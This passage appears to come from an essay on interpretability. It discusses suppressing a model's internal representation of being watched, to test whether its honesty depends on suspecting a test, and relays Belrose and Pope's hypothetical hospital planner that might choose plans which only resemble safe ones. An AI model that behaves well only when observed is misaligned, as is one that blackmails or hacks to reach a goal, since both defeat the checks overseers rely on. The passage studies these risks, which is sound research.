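Internal evidence could help most with a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. In the riverbank example, the drug distinguished the two mothers by removing one mother's reason to act. If researchers can find the internal activity that represents being watched, they could try something similar by suppressing it and checking whether the model still tells a user about an error in her tax return. If it stops doing so, that would suggest its honesty depended on believing it was watched, although researchers would have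 to check that they hadn't simply damaged its ability to find errors.

An internal part that looks like a goal may mislead engineers. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second component picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. An engineer who found that component might conclude that the system wants to avoid lawsuits and would blackmail or hack to do so. Belrose and Pope instead expect that the system, if pushed hard enough, would choose plans that merely resemble safe ones, such as telling the staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. To find out what such a system pursues, engineers would have to examine how the two parts work together and then check their answer against the plans it chooses.
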